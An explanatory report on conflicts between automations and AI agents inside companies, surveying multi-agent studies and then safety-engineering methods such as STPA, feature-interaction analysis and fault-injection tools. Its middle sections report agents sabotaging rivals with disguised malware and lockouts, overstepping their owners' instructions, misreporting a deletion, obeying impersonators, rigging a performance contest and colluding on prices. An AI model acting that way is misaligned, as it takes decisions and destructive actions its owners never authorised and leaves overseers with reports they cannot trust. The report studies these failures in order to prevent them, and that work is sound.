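| Cloudflare's feature file fills with duplicates | Not by type; a rule against duplicates or a maximum number of rows would | That the query reads the column lists, if the record covers them |
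| A finance report counts sales three times | Not by type; a rule against repeated sales might | Which tables the report combines |
| A search service ignores a filter | Only if the consumer compares the results with its own request | Where the records came from, but not that they are wrong |

A lineage record has gaps wherever data leaves the systems it covers. If an employee exports the parts table to a spreadsheet and another agent reads the spreadsheet, the record may end at the export. When several jobs read data through one shared account, the record may show only the account and not the individual jobs.

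Agents make the record less complete because they can choose their data as they work. Montana and colleagues note that agents increasingly consume finished tables and are free to explore them. An agent that will need a table tomorrow may not be among last month's readers. But an agent can read a description that a script would ignore. Bauplan stores each column's description with the table so that agents can look it up before writing a query. A pricing agent that checked the description before every query might notice that "cents" had become "dollars", if the cleaning agent had updated the description and the pricing agent did not reuse yesterday's calculation.

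## What language-model agents do when their tasks conflict

An agent that rereads a column's description before each query can adapt to a change that would defeat a script. The same flexibility makes agents harder to predict when two automations work against each other. Two scripts would simply keep the invented service swinging between 16 and 32 servers. If the cost process is an agent, it may notice that its reductions never last, guess at the reason and look for a way round. ("Notice" and "guess" describe what an agent writes in its reasoning and does next, not an inner experience.)

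If the agent guesses correctly, it could ask operations which limit matters more, and that could end the swing. If it mistakes the extra servers for a fault, it might revoke the permission of whatever is adding them. The service might then be unable to grow on a busy day, and what had been a waste of money could become an outage. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents can now work for longer partly because they clear more obstacles by themselves. An agent with a single task may see another team's automation as one more obstacle.

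### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic tested this situation by running three copies of the same Claude model at once, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to migrate the same backend, the server side of an application, from Python to another language, but each had a different target language. The backend ran on a fourth machine that all three could change, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times per model and observed each run for four hours.

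The agents soon noticed interference with their work, and every model tested quickly treated it as deliberate obstruction, although the other agents were only following their own instructions. The agents then protected their own versions and sabotaged the others by disabling each other's accounts, running programs that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and installing malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

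Some agents weighed the harm before acting. In one excerpt, a copy of Mythos Preview considers revoking the other agents' access. It calls this very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but weighs that against an endless series of competing deployments that would make the live system unusable.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out, for example by removing their access rights.
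- **Passivity:** all but one agent refuse to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a resolution, such as standing down.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict is still going on after four hours.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or unsettled, with dozens of runs unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours; in some runs, a lockout came before a truce |
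| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98 percent of runs, in some cases after a lockout |

Mythos 5's 98 percent truce rate represents about 118 of the 120 runs. But a run also counts as a truce if one agent locks out the other two and later restores their access. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict productively, so a more capable model can reach a truce more often and still use force sooner. In a company, such a lockout could stop another department's work for an hour or more, even if the agents later settled the conflict.

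Anthropic suspects that a peaceful ending depends partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do. In many of the runs that ended well, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating. Anthropic suggests that a peaceful ending also depends on whether a model has the judgement to stop and defer to a person when the instructions are ambiguous.

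Such a run is a collision in the strict sense only at the beginning, when each agent's log shows it migrating the backend as instructed. Once an agent disables another's account, its log contains an action its owner never requested. An investigator would then have more evidence than in the case of the deleted server, although code disguised as another agent's work could lead them to the wrong team.

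### Why a truce can fail the owners

In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. This serves the owners fairly well, because it returns the choice of language to people who can make it.

In several runs with Mythos 5, however, the agents settled the question themselves. They proposed a tournament, built a version of the application in each language and compared performance. The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, conceded the codebase to the Rust agent and gave up their users' instructions.

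The contest was not entirely neutral either. In its reasoning, the Rust agent looked for measures that the others would accept as fair but that would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

Suppose the owner of the losing Go agent chose Go because the company's engineers know it and will have to maintain the program for years. A performance test would not measure that. The owner would find a finished migration in the wrong language and a record of an orderly agreement among three agents that had no authority to make it. The agreement may still be better for the company than four hours of sabotage, but the agents would have made a decision about priorities that belongs to managers.

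Giving up has a similar drawback. It avoids further damage, but the other agent wins because it persisted, whether or not its task was more important. A company can avoid both outcomes only if it decides in advance when an agent must stop and ask.

### When agents share a queue or a codebase

Agents can also obstruct each other without contradictory instructions. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

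An agent that asks more often has a better chance of getting a free place. But when every agent does this, they exhaust the shared resource without getting more work done. Anthropic gives totals for only one run, so they show how bad the problem can get but not what is typical.

Such problems are more likely when the agents are similar, because copies of one model tend to choose the same action even when many are available. In an early version of a programming test, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate lines of work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. If a company's departments all build agents on one model, many of those agents could respond to the same fault in the same way.

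Agents may also react to each other through shared records. In a pricing game, three to eight selling agents each had instructions to maximise their own profit. With a private message channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. This collusion harms customers rather than the sellers' owners, but it shows that removing a message channel does not isolate agents that can read the same data.

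The more agents rely on each other's work, the more they need to coordinate. In another experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security weaknesses in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 weaknesses while generating 27 million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Independent agents, each assigned to a part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the weaknesses the group found were outside the main code that the independent agents were directed to search. Within that code, the two methods found a similar number per token. An agent that missed a weakness did not spoil the others' work, so poor coordination did little harm.

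Writing a program together was much harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version.

The share of pull requests that the agents merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

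Newer models merged more, but Anthropic also measured how much they worked on the same files. For each agent, it averaged the share of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files that were mostly the agent's own work. For example, an agent that wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is low even though it worked on two shared files.

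| Model | Pull requests merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | The agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Little, because agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | A relatively large amount |

Agents that keep to their own files avoid conflicting edits, but they can still collide in other ways. In the earlier example, the operations and cost agents removed different replicas and together left the service with none.

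Telling the agents how to organise themselves helped little. Anthropic tried simply instructing them to form teams, giving them fixed roles, and having a "CEO" agent assign work to all the others. All three approaches produced similarly poor games. All the agents in a group had the same overall task, so the experiment shows miscoordination rather than conflict. It suggests that appointing one agent to direct the others may not be enough, although a person with authority over several departments might do better.

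### Confused ownership in *Agents of Chaos*

The agents in the migration test each had clear instructions, but an agent in a company may also have to work out whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by inviting twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of agents fail.

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model memory, tools and messaging. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could run commands, send email and take part in group chats. Each agent had one owner, but other people could also message it.

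In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete an email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, Ash wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server.

Another researcher claimed to be short of time and asked Ash for a list of emails. Ash gave him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the text of nine emails. In a third case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner. Ash recognised the deception in an existing conversation but accepted the false identity in a new private one. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and handed over administrative control.

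Shapira and colleagues argue that language-model agents lack a *stakeholder model*, a reliable representation of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each. In practice, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had made the most urgent, recent or forceful request. This weakness could cause trouble in a company even without an attacker. For example, the data team might make what it considers a legitimate request for finance's agent to delete old files, and the agent might delete something finance needs.

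Even two agents with the same owner may apply different rules. When a researcher asked two such agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents later discussed the request in a shared channel, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no lasting record of this rule in Mira's memory files. An agreement that ends a conflict between departments' agents could be lost in the same way when a new conversation begins.

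The study also includes an often-repeated example of two agents caught in a loop. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and another question. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues reported that the exchange had lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. On the study's website, however, they say it lasted about an hour before the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The shorter figure is safer to use because the website links to the conversation logs.

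In a less dramatic attempt with a longer-lasting result, Ash was asked to monitor a file. It started two background programs, neither with a stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and hard-to-manage programs, but left the existing ones running. In a company, each such program would be a new automation that may be missing from every inventory, including the agent owner's.

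Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often they do. They also gave the agents unusually wide permissions and did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. They describe eleven cases of failure and five in which the failure they expected did not occur. For example, an agent repeatedly refused to alter email records without going through the mail program, although it could have done so.

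### Agents that hold private information

Agents that know about each other may still fail to share important information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures between agents that act for different people or organisations, called *principals*. Each agent has private documents, tools and instructions. The agents share no files, but they can look each other up in a directory and send messages.

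The taxonomy, published in October 2026, lists 20 kinds of failure in four categories. It draws on more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The agents' interests were aligned in 374 scenarios, partly aligned in 56 and opposed in 58. Software labelled events in the records, and people checked the most important labels.

| Category | Kinds of failure | Example |
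|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent never contacts a listed agent that holds a document it needs |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | An agent reports a document as unavailable without asking the agent that has it |
| Verification | 4 | An agent finds a contradiction but acts as if it did not exist |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent follows a private instruction after contrary evidence has arrived |

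Whether an agent contacted another depended mostly on the wording of its task. Agents often ignored the directory unless the task named the documents that another agent held. A directory alone probably would not have saved the server in the invented security case, because the cost agent's task did not mention the security team.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Some agents repeated a calculation, but none verified a statement such as "I have no access". A group is therefore only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless something outside the agents checks their claims.

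Even a correct warning may have no effect. In one group of software-release scenarios, a security agent found a malicious package and recommended blocking the release, but the release agent shipped it anyway. In a simulated break-in, an analyst agent identified the compromised machine and objected when the lead agent reported isolating a different one. The lead had private instructions to cover up the facts and refused to change the target. The analyst's written account named the right machine, but its final entry for the isolated machine still listed the wrong one.

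Judging only the final result can hide these failures. In one dispute over a service contract, the two sides filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten checks, but the supplier's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the fault. In negotiations over other contracts, 73 of 175 valid agreements (about 42 percent) left possible joint gains unused, so they were off the Pareto frontier, in Hammond and colleagues' terms.

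Anthropic found a related weakness in groups of agents that shared a goal. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 runs. Groups of other models chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

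In a second test, on trust, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

Mythos 5's better result is compatible with the lack of checking that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed, because in Anthropic's test the reports the agent received already contained the contradictions. In a company, a false statement by one department's agent may not contradict anything another agent already has, so someone would have to look for the evidence.

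*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues (2025), examined seven systems in which agents work as a team. Shapira and colleagues report that it found circular exchanges and conversations that used more and more tokens. But Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that it studied agents designed to cooperate. The failures it found are closer to the bad handoff between two customer-service agents than to a conflict between finance and security.

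### How far the results apply to companies

For the migration test, Anthropic deliberately chose three instructions that could not all be carried out. Many conflicts between departments leave more room for agreement. In the invented scaling example, several server counts would satisfy both agents. Agents might settle such conflicts more easily if they found a compromise that worked for both.

The three agents in each run were also copies of one model, whereas a company's departments may buy agents from different suppliers. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave in more varied ways because they will have different models and backgrounds. It's hard to say whether this would make a truce more or less likely. Copies of Mythos 5 may agree readily because they reason alike, but a truce requires everyone's consent, so a single agent that keeps escalating could prevent one. A company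 therefore can't use the 98 percent figure to predict what will happen if one of its agents uses Mythos 5 and another uses Opus 4.6.

Giving the agents no arranged way to communicate is more realistic. Like the security script and the cost agent, they began without knowing about each other, and some later communicated through files and notes in the code. Companies have ticket systems and managers who can settle disputes, but these help only if an agent has instructions to use them, and the results on directories suggest that making a channel available may not be enough.

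An agent's permissions also affect how conflicts end. In the excerpt from Mythos Preview, the agent notes that it has full administrative control of the shared machine and could remove the others' access. An agent without such rights could still overwrite another's work but would find it harder to lock the other out. A company that gives its agents narrower permissions could expect fewer conflicts to end by force, though perhaps more to remain unresolved.

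The studies of ownership and private information also have limits. Researchers deliberately provoked many of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested each model with software suited to it, so they could not fully separate the model's effects from the software's, and they claim only that the failures occur. Many of their scenarios involve separate organisations with good reasons to keep secrets, whereas a single company can order its departments to share information, although privacy rules may limit what they can exchange.

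Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how its models appear. The reports of sabotage are somewhat easier to believe than the finding that Mythos 5 almost always reaches a truce, because that finding is good publicity and the reports are not. The company also chose which excerpts to publish. An independent test of several suppliers' models would be a better basis for comparing them.

Results for one model may not hold for the next, because training can change how an agent treats its rivals. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Replacing the model behind an agent may therefore change how the agent responds to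 interference, even if its instructions and permissions stay the same.

Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had observed in real deployment inspired the migration test, which makes it less likely that the test presents a conflict agents would never meet in practice. Anthropic doesn't describe the behaviour, say where it occurred or mention any damage, so the remark can't count as a documented collision between departments.

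## Finding possible collisions before deployment

The researchers who ran these experiments knew which tasks would clash because they had chosen them. A company has to find its own clashes, preferably before an automation goes live. The search has five steps:

1. List every automation with its owner, its triggers, its read set and write set, its assumptions and its speed.
2. Find the pairs that share a resource.
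3. State the invariants that the company needs.
4. Rank the pairs by the harm they could do.
5. Test the worst ones.

### The inventory

A hypothetical online shop runs its website on a scaling group of servers and keeps its orders in one database. It has six automations, the last of which is an agent that carries out schema migrations (changes to the structure of the database's tables).

| Automation and owner | Trigger and speed | Reads | Writes | Assumes |
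|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler (operations) | Runs every minute and acts within minutes | Servers, their processor use and health checks | Servers, and so their processor use | A server that fails its health checks is broken |
| Cost cleaner (finance) | Runs every night | Servers, their processor use, age of backups | Deletes servers idle for 14 days and backups older than 30 days | Nobody needs idle servers or old backups |
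| Security isolator (security) | Acts seconds after an alert | Alerts, the website's servers | Network rules, and so processor use and health checks | The server will still exist when the investigator arrives |
| Credential rotator (security) | Runs every 90 days and takes seconds | Age of the database password | Database password | Every process fetches the new password before signing in |
| Backup job (operations) | Runs every night and takes three hours | Database password, tables | Backups | The tables keep their structure for three hours |
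| Schema-migration agent (data) | Starts on request and takes minutes to hours | Database password, tables, backups | Tables | A backup exists if a change goes wrong |

The write sets include indirect effects, such as the isolator's effect on processor use.

Assumptions are the hardest column to fill in because they seem too obvious to write down. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental-car company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Ferries move cars with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive off at port, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed. The device relied on the assumption that only a thief moves a car with its engine off, and a ferry operator could have corrected that assumption at once.

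Asking each team for a list of its automations will miss the ones the team has forgotten. A useful cross-check is to list every account that can change a production resource and find out which process uses each one.

### The fifteen pairs

Before comparing the automations, the shop's teams agree on four invariants:

- A server under investigation exists until the investigator releases it.
- The company always has at least one backup that it can restore.
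- The company can recover deleted data for 90 days.
- The website always has enough healthy servers.

Six automations make 15 pairs. A pair needs attention if it fails Bernstein's conditions, that is, if one automation writes something that the other reads or writes. In the table, "high" harm means a permanent loss or an outage, "medium" means damage that people can repair, and "low" means waste or delay.

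| Pair | Shared resource | Possible conflict | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler, cost cleaner | Servers, processor use | The cleaner deletes idle spare servers and the autoscaler replaces them | Low |
| Autoscaler, isolator | Servers, processor use, health checks | The autoscaler terminates an isolated server | High |
| Autoscaler, rotator | None | None | |
| Autoscaler, backup job | None | None | |
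| Autoscaler, migration agent | None | None | |
| Cost cleaner, isolator | Servers, processor use | The cleaner deletes an isolated server after 14 days | High |
| Cost cleaner, rotator | None | None | |
| Cost cleaner, backup job | Backups | None while new backups keep arriving | |
| Cost cleaner, migration agent | Backups | A month after the agent removes a column, the cleaner deletes the last backup that contains it | High |
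| Isolator, rotator | None | None | |
| Isolator, backup job | None | None | |
| Isolator, migration agent | None | None | |
| Rotator, backup job | Database password | The job misses backups until someone gives it the new password | Low |
| Rotator, migration agent | Database password | The password changes during a migration, which stops halfway | Medium |
| Backup job, migration agent | Tables, backups | The backup contains some tables from before a change and some from after it | Medium |

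Eight pairs share a resource, and seven of those could conflict. Testing starts with the three high-harm conflicts. Ranking by harm makes sense at this stage because the company has little evidence about how often each conflict would occur.

The result depends on how complete and accurate the inventory is. Suppose the website's health check signs in to the database. When the rotator changes the password, servers that still hold the old one fail the check, and the autoscaler may terminate them all at once. The rating for the autoscaler and the rotator would change from "none" to "high", but only if someone knew how the health check worked.

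### A conflict among three automations

The backup job's owner set it to skip a night if it cannot connect, because the database is sometimes down for maintenance. One day the rotator changes the password, and nobody updates the job.

1. The job skips its backup every night from then on.
2. The cost cleaner keeps deleting backups older than 30 days.
3. After 31 nights, no backup is left.

Pairwise checking misses this because the invariant fails only when the rotator, the backup job and the cleaner all run. With only the rotator and the backup job, new backups stop but the old ones remain, so the company can still restore one. With only the cleaner and the backup job, a new backup replaces each one that the cleaner deletes. The cleaner and the rotator share nothing, so nobody checks that pair.

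According to Leveson and Thomas, traditional safety analysis assumes that analysts can examine interactions in pairs and then combine the results. They argue that this assumption often fails in systems that depend heavily on software.

Checking every group of three quickly becomes impractical as the number of automations grows. The shop has 20 such groups, but a company with 40 automations has 9,880, plus 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. At twenty minutes each, the pairs alone would take 260 hours to check.

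Sorting the inventory by resource avoids much of this work. If *w* automations write a resource and another *r* only read it, there are *w*(*w* − 1)/2 + *w* × *r* pairs to check. In the shop, the cleaner and the backup job write backups and the migration agent reads them, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 pairs. A price list that all 40 automations read and none changes gives no pairs. The sorted list also puts everything that affects backups in one place, so a reviewer who asks what could stop new backups from arriving may find the conflict among those three pairs.

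### Feature interactions in telephony

Telephone engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. A *feature* is a function, such as call forwarding, that a company adds to basic telephone service. Different developers usually write features at different times and test each one alone. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) reviews a decade of research on what happens when features run together.

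In a simple case, a customer has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. If a second call comes in during a conversation, the telephone system can either alert the customer or forward the call, so one of the two features won't work as intended.

Interactions between customers are harder to find. Suppose Alice has blocked calls from her telephone to Carol's number, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is on another call, the system connects her to Carol, even though each feature works as specified.

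Calder and colleagues give a formal test for such cases. Suppose that feature F₁ has property φ₁ when it runs alone, such as "Alice's telephone never reaches Carol", and that feature F₂ has property φ₂ when it runs alone. The features interact if their combination, F₁ ⊕ F₂, does not have both properties.

The same test applies to the shop. The isolator's property is that an isolated server keeps running until the investigator releases it. The autoscaler's property is that the group always returns to four healthy servers. Each property holds when its automation runs alone, but they don't both hold when the automations run together, because the autoscaler terminates the isolated server. If the isolator first removes the server from the group, the autoscaler starts a replacement and doesn't terminate the isolated server, so both properties hold. The test can therefore check a proposed repair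 as well as find the conflict.

In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave stresses that features can also help each other and that the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective. For example, when the isolator takes a server out of service, the company wants the autoscaler to start another. A rule that stopped the two from ever reacting to each other would prevent the loss of evidence but leave the website short of a server.

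Telephone researchers also had too many combinations to study in detail. According to Calder and colleagues, they preferred *filtering*, in which a quick check removes unlikely combinations and people analyse the rest. In *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, Kolberg and Magill developed a filter for a deregulated market in which services from many providers would have to work together. A company that buys agents from several suppliers is in much the same position. Calder and colleagues also prefer methods that need one description per service to methods that need one per pair. For 40 automations, that means writing 40 descriptions instead of 780.

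The evidence that these methods work in practice was thin. Calder and colleagues found few industrial-scale studies, and the papers that proposed complete development processes reported no experimental results. They also warn that a formal result applies only to the model and is useful only if engineers can relate it to the real system.

### Asking when a control action is unsafe

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in safety engineering for systems such as aircraft. It starts from the losses people want to prevent instead of from pairs of components. Analysts name these losses and the dangerous states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They diagram which controllers act on what and what information comes back. Then they look for unsafe control actions, and finally for the reasons a controller might take one.

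According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to two actions in the shop.

| The action is unsafe if the controller | Isolate a server | Delete a backup |
|---|---|---|
| withholds it | An intruder is still using the server | Old backups fill the storage, so the job cannot save a new one |
| gives it | The server is still in the scaling group, so the autoscaler will terminate it | The company has no newer backup that it can restore |
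| mistimes it | Responders have not yet copied the server's memory | The new backup is still incomplete |
| stops it too soon or prolongs it | The isolation ends while the intruder still has access, or lasts beyond 14 days, so the cleaner deletes the server | Does not apply, because a deletion has no duration |

Each entry should name the controller, the kind of error, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. For example, an analyst might write, "The cost cleaner deletes a backup while the company has no newer one it can restore, so the company may lose its data." The circumstances must describe the true state of the system, not what the controller believes. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail.

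This entry covers the conflict that the pairwise check missed. The analyst only has to ask when deleting a backup would do harm, and can do so without knowing that the rotator is involved. The analyst then asks how the company could end up with no newer backup, and one answer is a changed password.

STPA also covers several controllers acting on the same thing. Leveson and Thomas describe two controllers that manage one process without communicating. Each can act quickly, but either may make wrong assumptions about the other or leave the other a task that neither performs. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes conflicting control actions and missing or wrong communication with another controller among the possible causes that analysts should consider.

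*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, presents STPA-Teaming, a method for finding unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers. It examines gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in the controllers' authority, and uses an algorithm to group similar combinations so that their number stays manageable. In the shop, the autoscaler and the cleaner overlap because both can delete servers. Authority over a server should transfer from operations to security when the isolator acts, but the autoscaler receives no notice of the transfer.

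Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. But those aircraft were meant to work together. In a company, somebody first has to discover that two automations belong in the same analysis.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They teach the method, so an outside review would be stronger evidence. STPA also depends on the analysts' imagination, so an analyst who had never heard of scaling groups would probably leave the autoscaler out of the table.

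### Running the automations together

To test whether a suspected conflict happens, the company runs the automations together in a copy of its production systems, with copied data and credentials that work only there. The test succeeds if the invariants hold.

| Automations | Test | It succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler and isolator | Isolate a server in the scaling group and wait for several health checks | The server still exists |
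| Cost cleaner and isolator | Isolate a server and set the clock forward 15 days | The server still exists |
| Cost cleaner and migration agent | Have the agent remove a column and set the clock forward 90 days | Someone can restore the column |
| Rotator, backup job and cost cleaner | Change the password and run 31 nights at high speed | Someone can restore a backup |

The speeds in the inventory show how much time a test must cover. A one-week test of the three automations would end with more than three weeks of backups still in storage. The load also matters, because the invented service swung between 16 and 32 servers only within a certain range of traffic.

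Race conditions need a different technique, because two automations may run together a thousand times without the timing that causes a failure. The tester can pause one automation after it reads a resource, let the other act, and then let the first continue. The write skew that removes both replicas might take months to occur by chance, but this test would trigger it on the first attempt.

Xu and Sun's *Cross-System Interaction Failures* describes Sieve, a tool that does this systematically for Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. In Kubernetes, programs called controllers run control loops that keep a cluster of machines in the state its users want. Sieve first records a normal run of a controller. It then repeats the run while disturbing the controller in one of three ways: crashing it between two actions, showing it an out-of-date state, or hiding a change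 from it. Finally, Sieve compares the runs. A different end state or an extra deletion of stored data suggests a fault.

Sieve found 46 serious bugs in 10 controllers. Developers confirmed 35 of them and fixed 22. A related tool, Acto, tests a controller together with the application it manages, and found 56 bugs in 11 controllers. All of these bugs were in individual controllers, so the figures don't show how many collisions such tests would find. But the same three disturbances could expose a cost cleaner that relies on an old reading.

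### Checking every order of events

Even a thorough test covers only some of the possible orders of events. If two automations each take three steps, the steps can occur in 20 orders. With six such automations, there are about 137 billion. *Model checking* is an automated search through every state that a simplified description of the system can reach. It doesn't have to try each order separately, because many orders lead to the same state.

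A model of the shop's backups needs to track only whether the backup job has the current password and how old each backup is. In the model, the rotator can change the password, the job can make or skip a backup, and the cleaner can delete old backups. A model checker would find and list the sequence of events that leaves the backup store empty. AWS engineers used a formal model in this way after the DynamoDB outage.

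The number of states still grows quickly with each automation. Calder and colleagues report that nearly all the methods that combined a model of behaviour with required properties had this problem, and that few could search exhaustively. The model may also leave out a fact needed to detect the collision. For example, if it doesn't include passwords, the checker would find no fault in the backups.

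A mathematical proof can cover more states than a search. Xu and Sun describe Anvil, a framework that developers have used to build three Kubernetes controllers and prove them correct. Each proof shows that if the desired state stops changing, the system will eventually reach it and stay there.

The proof proceeds in steps from one condition, P, to the next, Q. The developer must show that:

- when P holds, the controller's next step brings about Q;
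- any step by any other component leaves P true or brings about Q.

A collision would violate the second requirement. In the shop, let P be "the isolated server exists and nobody has copied its disk" and Q be "someone has copied its disk". The autoscaler can terminate the server while P holds, which leaves neither P nor Q true, so the proof fails at the autoscaler's step. However, the proof covers only the components the developer has included in the model. Anvil's models include Kubernetes' built-in controllers, but a company would have to add finance's cost cleaner.

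### CSnake: joining short tests into a long failure

Some failures need several unusual conditions, and no single test creates them all. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an AWS outage on 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a bug led a manager program to move all the low-traffic pieces of data onto a few servers. Those servers' status reports were so long that they arrived late. The manager took the servers for unhealthy, removed them and moved their data to others, which then sent long reports too. A test would have exposed the cycle only if the pieces had little traffic and enough of them ended up on one server.

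CSnake looks for each link of such a cycle in a separate test and then joins the links:

1. It takes the tests that developers have already written for a system and runs them normally.
2. It repeats a test with one fault, such as an error, a delay in a loop, or a health check that gives the opposite of its true answer.
3. It compares the runs. If fault A leads to fault B only in the disturbed run, it records the link A → B.
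4. It joins links from different tests, such as A → B and B → A, and reports a possible failure when they form a circle.

Two links may need conditions that cannot occur together, so before joining them, CSnake checks whether the shared fault arose in a similar way in both tests. It also runs each test five times because distributed systems don't behave identically every time.

Finding one failure in the database HBase took three tests, because no existing test combined all the conditions for it. In the first, a delay in assigning data to servers produced errors. In the second, which used only three servers, such an error left the load balancer with too few servers to work. In the third, which ran for longer, a failing load balancer caused endless attempts to repeat the assignments, which added to the delay.

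Qian and colleagues applied CSnake to HBase, the data-processing system Flink, and the storage systems OZone and HDFS (two versions). They report 15 new self-sustaining failures, of which developers had confirmed five and fixed two. A simpler method, which injects one fault and checks whether it causes itself within the same test, missed 11 of the 15.

Many of CSnake's warnings were false. It reported 121 groups of possible cycles, and Qian and colleagues judged 17 of them (14 percent) to be real, including two duplicates. When they allowed at most one injected delay per cycle, 16 of 54 groups (about 30 percent) were real. On one system, most false warnings described competition for resources that the system's developers already knew about and accepted. According to Qian and colleagues, somebody who knows the system can dismiss these fairly easily. But when a cycle crosses departments, there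 may be nobody who knows all the systems involved.

The tool needs a program's compiled code and tests, and it works only with programs that run on the Java platform, so a company could rarely use it on agents and cloud services from several suppliers. The company could still join short tests. In the shop, one test shows that a new password stops the backups, and another shows that the cleaner deletes the last backup when no new ones arrive. Together, they reveal the conflict among three automations without a month-long test of all three. The team would still have to check that both conditions can last long enough, for example that nobody would correct the password within 30 days.

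### "Mutiny!": one wrong value in Kubernetes

*Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (Barletta, Cinque and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when controllers act correctly on a wrong value. Kubernetes controllers coordinate by reading and changing one data store, which holds the current and desired state of the cluster. In early trials with ordinary fault-injection tools, which cause crashes and delays, Kubernetes always recovered, so the researchers changed the stored information instead.

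The researchers gave a cluster of five virtual machines three kinds of work: starting applications, adding copies of them, and moving them off a failed machine. Each of the 8,782 experiments introduced a single fault by flipping one bit of a value, replacing a value with an extreme or wrong one, or dropping a message so that an update never arrived.

| Effect on the cluster | Share of experiments |
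|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
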